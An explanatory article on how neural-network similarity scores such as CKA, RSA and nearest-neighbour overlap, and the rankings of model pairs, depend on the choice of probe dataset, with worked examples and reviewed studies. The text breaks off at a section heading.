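# Stability of model similarity rankings across probe datasets

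## How two models are compared, and why the choice of inputs matters

To find out whether two neural networks have learned similar things, researchers can feed both networks the same inputs, record the internal activations that each input produces, and compute a score for how alike the two sets of activations are. The shared inputs are called the *probe dataset*, and they need not come from either network's training data.

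The similarity score depends on the probe dataset as well as the two models, which makes it hard to say which models resemble each other. For example, among three image models A, B and C, A and B might be the highest-scoring pair on photographs of everyday objects, while A and C score highest on microscope slides of tissue. Whether A is more similar to B or to C would then depend on the images used.

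The choice of images can change which models appear most similar. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models with one another on 23 image datasets. Models trained to match pictures with captions were most similar on natural photographs, while a group of models trained on pictures alone were most similar on satellite images and tissue slides.

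A *similarity ranking* orders pairs of models from most to least similar on one probe dataset. How well that order holds when the inputs change is an empirical question, and the answer bears on a larger claim about AI models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable models are converging on one shared representation of the world.

### From activations to relations between inputs

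A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The list from a chosen layer is the model's *representation* of that input. Stacking the lists for n inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron in the layer. The choice of layer matters because different layers give different lists. For image classifiers, Ciernik and colleagues typically use the second-to-last layer. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) writes a representation as $f_\theta(X)$, a combination of a trained model $f_\theta$ and the data $X$, and concludes that the models alone are unlikely to explain fully why two representations agree.

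Subtracting one list from the other, number by number, is not a sound way to compare two models. The lists may differ in length. For example, a standard ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) gives 2,048 numbers per image at its second-to-last layer, while a base-size vision transformer gives 768. Even when the lengths match, the seventeenth number in one model has no special connection with the seventeenth in the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers usually assume the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Two sets of representations can also look quite different but match after one of them is rotated.

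A useful score should therefore be unaffected by some differences between representations, but not too many. If you multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the network's output stays the same. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that if a score is unaffected by all such transformations, it generally gives the same result for every representation once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, however different the models are. They argued that a score should instead be unaffected only by rotations and reflections (including any reordering of neurons) and uniform changes of scale, which preserve the relative distances between the inputs' activations.

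Two models can be compared by the distances each one puts between the same inputs. Neuroscientists had already faced the problem of matching the units of a computational model with the recording channels of a brain scanner. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed building a table for each system that records how differently it represents every pair of stimuli. The tables have the same rows and columns for every system, so researchers can compare them without matching individual units. In an example from Huh and colleagues, a text model and an image model are aligned if the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the first is about the same as the similarity between pictures of an apple and an orange in the second.

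### CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap

The measures in common use differ in how they compare the two tables.

*Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment with a linear kernel) starts from dot products. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' matrices for the same n inputs, after subtracting each column's mean. Then $XX^\top$ is an n-by-n table of dot products between inputs in the first model, and $YY^\top$ is the same for the second. Kornblith and colleagues define

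$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals what you get by multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding everything up. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

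Rewriting the formula shows what dominates it. Let $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ those of $YY^\top$. The eigenvalues are proportional to how much the representations vary along each principal direction, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

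If one direction carries ten times as much variance as another in both models, agreement on it counts a hundred times as much in linear CKA. The score therefore mostly reflects agreement on the few directions in which the inputs differ most, and fine distinctions barely affect it.

*RBF CKA* replaces the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and is otherwise computed the same way. The width $\sigma$ is usually a fraction of the median distance between inputs. If $\sigma$ is a fifth of the median, two inputs a distance $\sigma$ apart get a kernel value of 0.61, and two inputs at the median distance get about 0.000004. A narrow kernel therefore makes the score sensitive to local structure, because only close neighbours contribute much. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

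*RSA* (representational similarity analysis) turns the idea from neuroscience into a single number. List the entries below the diagonal of each model's table of distances, and correlate the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(v(S),\,v(S')\big)$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the tables, and $v$ lists the $n(n-1)/2$ distinct entries of each. Klabunde and colleagues note that the original version used Spearman correlation at this step, which depends only on the order of the distances. Each pair of inputs has one entry, and most pairs are far apart. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and at most 10,000 of them join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. RSA therefore mainly measures the broad layout of the inputs.

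*Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap* does away with the distances altogether. For each input $i$, find the $k$ inputs closest to it in the first model, $N_k(i)$, and the $k$ closest in the second, $N'_k(i)$. The score is the average share they have in common:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

For example, suppose two models each represent a photograph by a single number, the probe dataset has five photographs, and $k=1$.

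| Photograph | Number in model A | Number in model B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0 | 1 | wolf | cat |
| wolf | 1 | 10 | dog | truck |
| cat | 3 | 0 | wolf | dog |
| truck | 9 | 4.5 | car | car |
| car | 10 | 3 | truck | truck |

The models agree on the neighbour of the truck and of the car and disagree on the other three, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Now take the wolf out. In both models the dog's nearest neighbour becomes the cat and the cat's becomes the dog, the vehicles stay as they were, and the score is 1. Neither model changed. (Five inputs are absurdly few, and random picks would already agree a quarter of the time. In general the chance level is about $k/n$.)

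Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are among the $k$ nearest. Their order has no effect, and an input that just misses the top $k$ counts the same as one at the far end of the space. Huh and colleagues chose the measure partly for this reason. CKA measures agreement across every pair of inputs, and they doubted that it was worth requiring models to agree on exactly how similar, say, an orange is to Bill Gates.

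### What the models were trained to do

Models also differ in their *training objective*, the task they are trained to do. Most image models fall into three families. A *supervised* model learns to predict labels that people have attached to images. A familiar example is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 object categories. A *self-supervised* model learns from images alone. DINOv2, for example, learned from 142 million unlabelled images, partly by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Other models in this family learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. An *image-text* model learns to match images with their captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

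The families differ in what information their training encourages a network to keep. A supervised network can succeed by keeping whatever separates its classes, whereas image-text training favors keeping what people mention in captions. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that, with enough scale, these different objectives stop producing different representations.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

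Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, training data and data types differ. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave. In their analogy, images and sentences are shadows of one world, and models trained on either recover that same world. "Convergence" can mean that separately trained models have similar representations, or that their representations become more similar as the models grow more capable. The hypothesis requires the second meaning because it is about how models are changing.

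They give three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks should leave less room for models to differ. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large ones from settling on needlessly different answers.

There is a mathematical argument too, for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of data, such as images or text, is a one-to-one record of them. A *contrastive* learner is trained to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the dot product of two representations satisfies

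$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c$$

where $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of observing $a$ near $b$, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$, a measure of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. One-to-one records preserve these probabilities, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only for one-to-one records, and real captions leave a great deal out.

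If models reached that endpoint, linear CKA between any two of them would be 1 on every probe dataset, because centring removes the constant. All pairs would tie, so there would be no ranking to change. Rankings can shift only because current models are still some way from that endpoint.

In the original work, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with each other and, separately, with language models. The first comparison used 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of many sizes, trained by classification, by self-supervision or on image-text pairs. Sixty were ResNets trained by self-supervision on real and synthetic image collections, and one was a ResNet with random weights. The probe dataset was 1,000 validation images from Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and the similarity score was neighbour overlap with $k=10$. To measure capability, they used the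 19 classification tasks of the VTAB benchmark and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. However, most of the 78 are small networks that differ chiefly in their training images, so the result probably reflects the quality of training data as much as scale.

The vision-language comparison is more striking, and most later work refers to it. A language model cannot take a photograph as input, so the probe dataset has to pair images with text. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions from the WIT dataset. The image goes into the vision model, its caption goes into the language model, and the score measures whether images with similar representations have captions with similar representations. The language models came from the BLOOM,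 OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained by ImageNet-21K classification, masked autoencoding (reconstructing hidden parts of an image), DINOv2, CLIP, or CLIP with further training on ImageNet labels. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, again with $k=10$.

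The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models scored highest, as expected, since they learn from captions, and their scores fell after further training on ImageNet labels.

The top score was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Chance is about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Keeping the best of many layer pairs can only raise the score. The choice of measure also mattered. In their first attempts, CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same data type, and the vision-language trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to fewer neighbours. They found an increase in local agreement among 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, which is much narrower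 than the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) have since re-examined the hypothesis.

### Level, ranking and trend

"The result changes on other data" can mean several things, and people arguing about convergence often conflate them. Write $s_D(f,g)$ for the score of models $f$ and $g$ on probe dataset $D$. Changing $D$ can change the *level* of the scores (how high they are overall), the *ranking* (the order of the model pairs by score), or the *trend* (whether and how the scores rise with the capability of the models).

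Similarity scores can change between datasets without changing the ranking of model pairs. Suppose the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on photographs. If they score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on tissue slides, every score has dropped by 0.3 but the order is the same. If they instead score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 on the slides, the average is the same as on photographs, but the model most similar to A is now C instead of B.

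Overall shifts in similarity scores between datasets are common and often have little to do with the models. In a further experiment, Huh and colleagues found that longer and more detailed captions raised the average vision-language score. For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model, Koepke and colleagues report a neighbour overlap of 0.135 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 0.008 when the neighbours come from a pool of 15 million image-text pairs, with $k=10$ both times. In the larger pool, the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the query, so it is harder for the two models to agree on them. The lower score therefore does not show that the models became less alike in any useful sense. Ciernik and colleagues correlate the scores of all model pairs on one dataset with their scores on another, which removes the effect of an overall shift because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation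 unchanged.

Koepke and colleagues found that alignment rose much less with language-model strength when they used a million Wikipedia pairs instead of 1,024, so the larger probe dataset affected the trend as well as the level of alignment. Among vision models, the link between similarity and performance also varies with the images. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of high-performing models with dissimilar representations on ImageNet-1k, but none on datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers.

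If two probe datasets put all model pairs in exactly the same order of similarity, then any rank correlation between similarity and a fixed measure of capability is the same on both. But two datasets can show the same trend and still rank the pairs differently. For example, strong models could be more alike than weak ones on both photographs and tissue slides, while the order among pairs of strong models was completely different. The trend would then not help someone choose between two strong models for work on tissue slides.

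## Why changing the inputs can change which models look alike

A probe dataset can only show whether two models agree about properties that vary across its inputs. If every photograph shows a red flower, the images reveal little about how either model handles colour. Changing the dataset changes which features of the same models are compared, and that alone can reverse a similarity ranking.

### A worked example with three models

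This example is invented, and much simpler than any real network. Suppose four numbers describe every image: the shape of the object ($s$), its colour ($u$), its texture ($v$) and its position in the frame ($w$). The four are uncorrelated across images. Each model represents an image by two of them:

- model 1 by shape and colour, $(s,u)$
- model 2 by shape and texture, $(s,v)$
- model 3 by colour and position, $(u,w)$

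Write $S$, $U$, $V$ and $W$ for the variances of the four features over the n images in the probe dataset, and subtract each column's mean, as linear CKA requires. Because the features are uncorrelated, $X^\top X$ for model 1 is a diagonal matrix with entries $nS$ and $nU$, and its norm is $n\sqrt{S^2+U^2}$. For models 1 and 2, the only non-zero entry of $Y^\top X$ is $nS$, which comes from the shape column that both models have. The factors of $n$ cancel, leaving

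$$\mathrm{CKA}(1,2)=\frac{S^2}{\sqrt{S^2+U^2}\,\sqrt{S^2+V^2}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(1,3)=\frac{U^2}{\sqrt{S^2+U^2}\,\sqrt{U^2+W^2}}$$

Models 2 and 3 have no feature in common, so they always score 0.

Suppose one probe dataset has photographs of assorted objects, whose shapes vary a lot, so $S=4$ and the other variances are 1. A second has photographs of flowers, which have similar shapes but differ in colour and texture, so $S=1$, $U=V=2$ and $W=1$.

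| Probe dataset | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| assorted objects | $16/(\sqrt{17}\sqrt{17})=16/17\approx 0.94$ | $1/(\sqrt{17}\sqrt{2})=1/\sqrt{34}\approx 0.17$ |
| flowers | $1/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{5})=1/5=0.20$ | $4/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{5})=4/5=0.80$ |

The closest match to model 1 is model 2 on assorted objects and model 3 on flowers, although none of the models has changed.

The variances enter the formula squared, so modest differences between datasets matter. If all four variances are 1, both pairs score 0.5. From there, any increase in the variance of shape makes models 1 and 2 the more similar pair, and any decrease makes it models 1 and 3. If every object has the same shape, models 1 and 2 score 0 even though both record shape perfectly.

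Switching to RSA would not help. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between two models' squared distances approaches the same four values as the number of images grows.

Real networks have thousands of correlated features and respond to them nonlinearly, so a new dataset can change much more than a few variances.

### When the raw inputs already resemble one another

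In the example, models 1 and 2 scored highly on assorted objects because both kept information about shape. Agreement can also come from the images, even if neither network has learned anything. Two photographs with large areas of blue sky have similar pixel values, so almost any early layer will give them similar activations, whatever its weights.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this by comparing the first layers of two pairs of ResNet-18s on 20 images from CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten categories). They made the first pair by adding heavy random noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet, with different noise for each copy. The second pair was the intact ImageNet network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA was 0.99 for the noisy pair and 0.95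 for the second pair, even though you would expect the second pair to be more alike.

Their remedy is to remove whatever part of each model's similarity table the raw inputs can explain:

1. Compute $K_0$, the table of dot products between the raw inputs (for images, between their pixel values).
2. Compute $K$, the table of dot products between one model's representations of the same inputs.
3. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that fits $K$ best by least squares. It is $\hat\alpha=\langle K_0,K\rangle/\langle K_0,K_0\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding everything up.
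4. Subtract it: $dK=K-\hat\alpha K_0$.
5. Set any negative eigenvalues of $dK$ to zero. A genuine table of dot products has none, but the subtraction can create some, and CKA needs a genuine table.
6. Do the same for the other model, and compute CKA between the two corrected tables.

For RSA, the tables hold distances instead of dot products, and the fifth step is unnecessary because a rank correlation works on any two lists of numbers.

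Suppose two models' tables are $K_0+A$ and $K_0+B$, where no two of $K_0$, $A$ and $B$ overlap. Let the squared entries of $K_0$ add up to 9, and those of $A$ and $B$ to 1 each. The score is $9/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{10})=0.9$ before the correction and 0 after it, because the tables share only $K_0$, which comes from the inputs. For the ResNets, the corrected scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, the reverse of their order before the correction.

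Cui and colleagues then ran two larger tests. The first checked whether a similarity measure could tell related networks from random ones. They compared an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. The second test is more relevant to similarity rankings. They made six copies of a trained network with increasing amounts of noise in the weights, so they knew the true order of similarity to the original in advance. They then checked how often a measure scored each copy as clearly closer to the original than the next, noisier copy, given the spread of scores across 19 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 (with blurred images, altered contrast and so on).

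| Share of cases in which the measure succeeded | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| related pairs told from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| noisier copies ordered, across 19 corruptions | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| noisier copies ordered, within one domain | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The last two rows suggest that drawing images from many domains lowers CKA's success rate far more than the correction raises it. CKA separated the copies in 65% of cases when all the images came from one domain, and in 18% when they came from 19. The other 82% are not all reversals, because an unclear order also counts as a failure. The correction raised the success rate from 18% to only 29%.

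The result in the first row depends on how the random networks are made. In a preprint of the same work, Cui and colleagues also made them by shuffling a trained network's weights instead of adding noise. With these shuffled networks as the comparison, ordinary CKA already picked out 41% of the related pairs, and the correction raised this to 51%.

The correction made the biggest difference where each comparison used different probe data. Cui and colleagues took XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained on more English than any other language, and trained it further on a task in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They then compared each resulting model with the original on test sentences in the same language. Further training on a language less like English should change the model more, so CKA should be higher for languages more like English. The rank correlation between CKA and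 similarity to English was −0.23 before the correction, because the Russian sentences made the two models look alike, and 0.72 after it. These correlations are imprecise because there were only four languages. The same test on four styles of image gave a smaller gain, from 0.68 to 0.75. The correction barely changed the result of another test, which measured whether similar networks have similar accuracy on corrupted images (0.139 to 0.145).

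The method assumes that the raw inputs add a simple part to each model's table, which works best in early layers. In the main test, neither ordinary nor corrected scores distinguished related networks from random ones beyond the fourth of eight blocks. Comparisons of trained models often use the second-to-last layer, as Ciernik and colleagues do, but the correction is likely to help least there. Cui and colleagues also expect ordinary CKA to be adequate when every comparison uses one domain.

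### Different features, same layout

Two models can also look alike because the different features they use are correlated in the probe dataset. Suppose one model represents an image only by its colour and another only by its texture. Linear CKA then equals $r^2$, the squared correlation between colour and texture in the probe dataset. The models score 0.81 if the correlation is 0.9, and 0 on a dataset where colour and texture are uncorrelated.

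In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call the misleadingly high score a *mimic effect*. They call it a *modulation effect* when the score between the same two systems depends on the stimuli. They ran four studies, starting with one simple enough to check by hand.

In that study, each stimulus is a point in a plane, and the points form two clusters of 50. One system compares points by the distance between them (with a Gaussian kernel), and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the first dataset, the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart. Points in different clusters are far apart by both measures, so the two systems' tables correlate strongly. In the second dataset, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are still 9.9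 units apart, so the distance-based system separates the clusters, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle-based system mostly doesn't. The correlation between the tables is therefore low.

In the second study, Dujmović and colleagues trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and others on copies of the images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These other networks classified perfectly when the pixel was present and were near chance without it, so they had learned to use the pixel and ignore the rest of the image.

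The pixel positions differed across three conditions. In the "positive" condition, categories that the normal network represented as similar had pixels close together. In the other two, the distances between pixels were unrelated or negatively related to the normal network's distances. On images without the pixel, all three kinds of network had low RSA scores with the normal network. On images with the pixel, the positive networks scored almost as high as a second normally trained network would, and the others scored much lower.

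Adding one pixel to each test image put three conditions that had shown no detectable difference into a clear order: positive, then unrelated, then negative. The test statistics are in the supplement to an earlier version of *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. The scores came from 50 images, the five most typical of each category, so the layout of the categories probably affected them more than it would in an ordinary test set.

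The other two studies compared networks with brains. In the third, Dujmović and colleagues used 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They replaced the pixel with a 5-by-5 white patch. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs, as long as the positions of the patches mirrored the distances in the monkey data.

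These positions were tuned to produce the result, and similar arrangements may be unlikely to arise naturally. In the fourth study, Dujmović and colleagues therefore ignored the brain data and placed the pixels by the ordinary hierarchy of the categories. Pixels for animate things were near one another, and within that group, face pixels were near other face pixels and body pixels near other body pixels. Networks trained on these images were about as similar to human inferior temporal cortex as normally trained networks were. The score was significantly lower when the pixels for each category were in random places.

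Many features of real images follow the same hierarchy of categories. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ in all three from ships and aeroplanes. A model that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could therefore agree on which categories are close, and look similar on a probe dataset that covers many categories. On a dataset of dogs alone, this hierarchy would no longer make the two models look similar.

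Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such confounds plausible without showing that any published result is due to one. Showing that would require finding the responsible feature among the many in a photograph. The correction for raw inputs is unlikely to remove the problem. One pixel hardly affects the dot product between two images, so subtracting a multiple of $K_0$ would leave most of the structure that the pixel networks produce. A more direct approach is to manipulate the suspected feature, as Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) urge in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, or to choose stimuli on which the models should differ.

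### Symmetric stimuli and equivalent systems

In the cases so far, the inputs made different systems look too similar. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that when the stimuli have a symmetry, systems that do the same job equally well can look different.

Suppose the stimuli are directions on a circle, and a system has four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ doesn't change what the system can do, because a linear readout rotated by the same angle still recovers every direction exactly.

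The similarity table does change, though. Suppose the four stimuli are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If $\varphi=0$, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the dot product between any two different stimuli is 0. If $\varphi=45$ degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at about 0.71. Stimuli 90 degrees apart share one active neuron, so their dot product is 0.5. After centring, CKA between the two versions is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx 0.82$, even though they would perform equally well on any task that treats all directions alike.

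Linear CKA is unaffected by a rotation of the representation space, but turning the preferred directions also changes the angles between representations, because the activations bend at zero. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the full table stays the same only if the symmetry acts on the representations as a rotation or reflection, which nothing in most networks guarantees. They add that a finite set of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect, so this confound also depends on the choice of inputs.

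To test the idea on learned representations, they trained 1,000 small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The networks differed in their random starting weights, and each learned its own offset $\varphi$. Among those with 15 active neurons, CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). A network's offset was almost unrelated to how well it reproduced the images (correlation 0.03).

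The effect should be weaker in large networks. If the range of directions to which each neuron responds stays the same, the variation in the normalised dot product is $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of neurons and a multiple of four. That is 0.5 for 4 neurons and about 0.025 for 16. However, training can restore the variation, as it did in some of the simulations when 15 neurons aligned into four groups or all but four stopped responding. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the similarity tables of three standard vision models, including a small DINOv2, change when the same rotated images start from a different angle. They present this only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, and make no claim about how large or common it is. If it does matter in practice, it would matter more for images with no right way up, such as tissue slides, than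 for most photographs.

The correction for raw inputs cannot remove this effect in general. The raw table $K_0$ has the same symmetry as the stimuli, so its overlap with a model's table is the same for every offset, and so is $\hat\alpha$. The method therefore subtracts the same thing from both systems:

$$dK_\varphi-dK_{\varphi'}=(K_\varphi-\hat\alpha K_0)-(K_{\varphi'}-\hat\alpha K_0)=K_\varphi-K_{\varphi'}$$

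In the four-neuron case, $\hat\alpha$ is ½ for any offset, and the entries for neighbouring stimuli still differ by 0.5 after the correction. Centring and removing negative eigenvalues can still change the final score, so the correction may sometimes help, but it is not guaranteed to work.

Networks that compute the same function can look different even when the stimuli have no symmetry. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) analysed two-layer linear networks trained on the same task until they computed the same function. Whether their similarity tables matched depended on the size of the random starting weights. In very wide networks, large starting weights also made networks trained on different tasks look alike. Simulations of deeper, nonlinear networks likewise gave different RSA scores for pairs that computed the same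 function. Grant and colleagues list the input stimuli among the choices that can "impact and even invert" the conclusion of a comparison. However, the cases they work out vary the starting weights and the width, so they support the general warning but don't show an inversion caused by the inputs. The three-model example demonstrates that more clearly.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Probe datasets also differ in how familiar they are to the models. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score for single inputs that shows where two models differ. For input $i$, the score is the cosine between two rows, one from each model's dot-product table, that compare $i$ with every other input. The score is high if both models place the input in the same position relative to the rest.

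Kolling and colleagues applied it to pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. These pairs usually have a CKA above 0.9 at the second-to-last layer. Yet about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and these were mostly the images on which the two networks' predictions disagreed. They then altered 10% of the test images so that they no longer resembled the training data. The altered images scored lower than the unaltered ones for every type of alteration, including adversarial changes designed to fool one of the two networks being compared.

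This suggests that training determines a model's representations mainly for the kind of input it was trained on, and that its representations of other inputs depend more on chance. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one score and uses altered copies of familiar images instead of a new domain. It also concerns the level of similarity, not the ranking. The ranking would change only if some pairs lost more agreement than others, which could happen, for example, if two of three models had seen medical images in training and the third had not.

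Unfamiliar data doesn't always lower the score either. The Russian sentences raised CKA between the original and retrained language models, and random networks, to which every input is equally unfamiliar, scored 0.99. Ordinary CKA combines learned agreement with similarity that comes from the raw inputs. As the inputs become less familiar, learned agreement may well fall while the similarity from the raw inputs stays the same or grows.

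### Sampling noise is a different problem

Scores also vary because a probe dataset is a sample. A second set of 1,000 photographs from the same source would give slightly different scores, and two pairs of models with nearly equal scores might swap places in the ranking. This sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs.

Small samples can also bias a score. Suppose two layers each have $p$ neurons whose activations are independent random noise. With $n$ inputs, the linear CKA between the layers is about $p/(n+p)$. For 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs that is 0.5, even though the layers have nothing in common. With 99,000 inputs it falls to 0.01. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth list this finite-sample bias separately from the structure that representations inherit from the probe inputs. More data of the same kind removes the bias but not the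 inherited structure.

In the three-model example, a few dozen photographs of assorted objects would give rough estimates of the scores. With more photographs, the estimates would settle at 0.94 and 0.17, not at the 0.20 and 0.80 that hold for flowers, because the two datasets have different variances regardless of their size.

Researchers often measure sampling error with the bootstrap. They draw inputs at random from the probe dataset, with repeats allowed, recompute the similarity scores, and see how much the scores vary over many draws. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) develops a version for RSA that supports conclusions about new stimuli and new experimental subjects at the same time, and tests it on simulated data from deep networks and on brain recordings. Its conclusions apply only to new stimuli from the same source as the old ones. A bootstrap over enough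 photographs can show that one pair of models is more similar than another on photographs of that kind, but researchers have to run the models on tissue slides to find out whether the ranking also holds there.

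## Measuring whether a ranking carries over, and what 23 image datasets show

A similarity ranking carries over if the model pairs that score highest on one probe dataset also score highest on another. Checking this requires many models, because three models give only three pairs to rank. It also requires many datasets, because any two might agree or disagree for reasons specific to them. Ciernik and colleagues scored every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then measured how well the scores on one dataset predict the scores on another.

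### One number for each pair of datasets

The 64 models are general-purpose, each trained on a dataset at least as large as ImageNet-1k. Thirty are supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text. Forty are transformers and 24 are convolutional networks. The models have between 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Ciernik and colleagues left out models trained on specialised or synthetic images.

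Twenty of the probe datasets come from a benchmark for testing CLIP-like models. The other three come from Breeds, which regroups ImageNet's categories into broader ones. The datasets fall into four categories:

| Category | Datasets |
| --- | --- |
| natural, multi-domain (many kinds of object or scene) | ImageNet-1k, Entity-30, Living-17 and NonLiving-26 (the three from Breeds), Caltech-101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Pascal VOC 2007, Country211 |
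| natural, single-domain (one kind of object) | Cars, FGVC Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, GTSRB (traffic signs), SVHN (house numbers) |
| specialised | PatchCamelyon (tissue slides), Diabetic Retinopathy (photographs of the retina), EuroSAT (satellite images), RESISC45 (aerial images) |
| structured | DTD (textures), FER2013 (facial expressions), Dmlab (views of a 3D maze) |

For each model and dataset, Ciernik and colleagues cropped the images to 224 by 224 pixels, took the model's representations from a layer near its output, and scaled each representation to length 1. They then computed linear CKA for every pair of models. The 64 models form $64\times 63/2=2{,}016$ pairs, so each dataset $A$ gives a list $s_A$ of 2,016 similarity scores.

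To compare datasets $A$ and $B$, they put the two lists in the same order and calculated the Pearson correlation between them:

$$r(A,B)=\mathrm{corr}(s_A,\,s_B)$$

They call this the *similarity consistency* of the two datasets. It equals 1 if the scores on $B$ are an exact linear function of the scores on $A$ with a positive slope, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

In the earlier example, the three pairs of models A, B and C scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on photographs. If every score is 0.3 lower on tissue slides, the consistency is 1. If A–B and A–C swap scores instead, the consistency is 0.14.

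The 23 datasets form $23\times 22/2=253$ pairs, so the full procedure gives 253 correlations. Their average shows how well scores on one dataset usually predict scores on another, and their spread shows how much this depends on which two datasets you pick. Ciernik and colleagues compare training objectives by repeating the procedure with only some of the model pairs, such as those in which both models are self-supervised.

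### How many images the scores need

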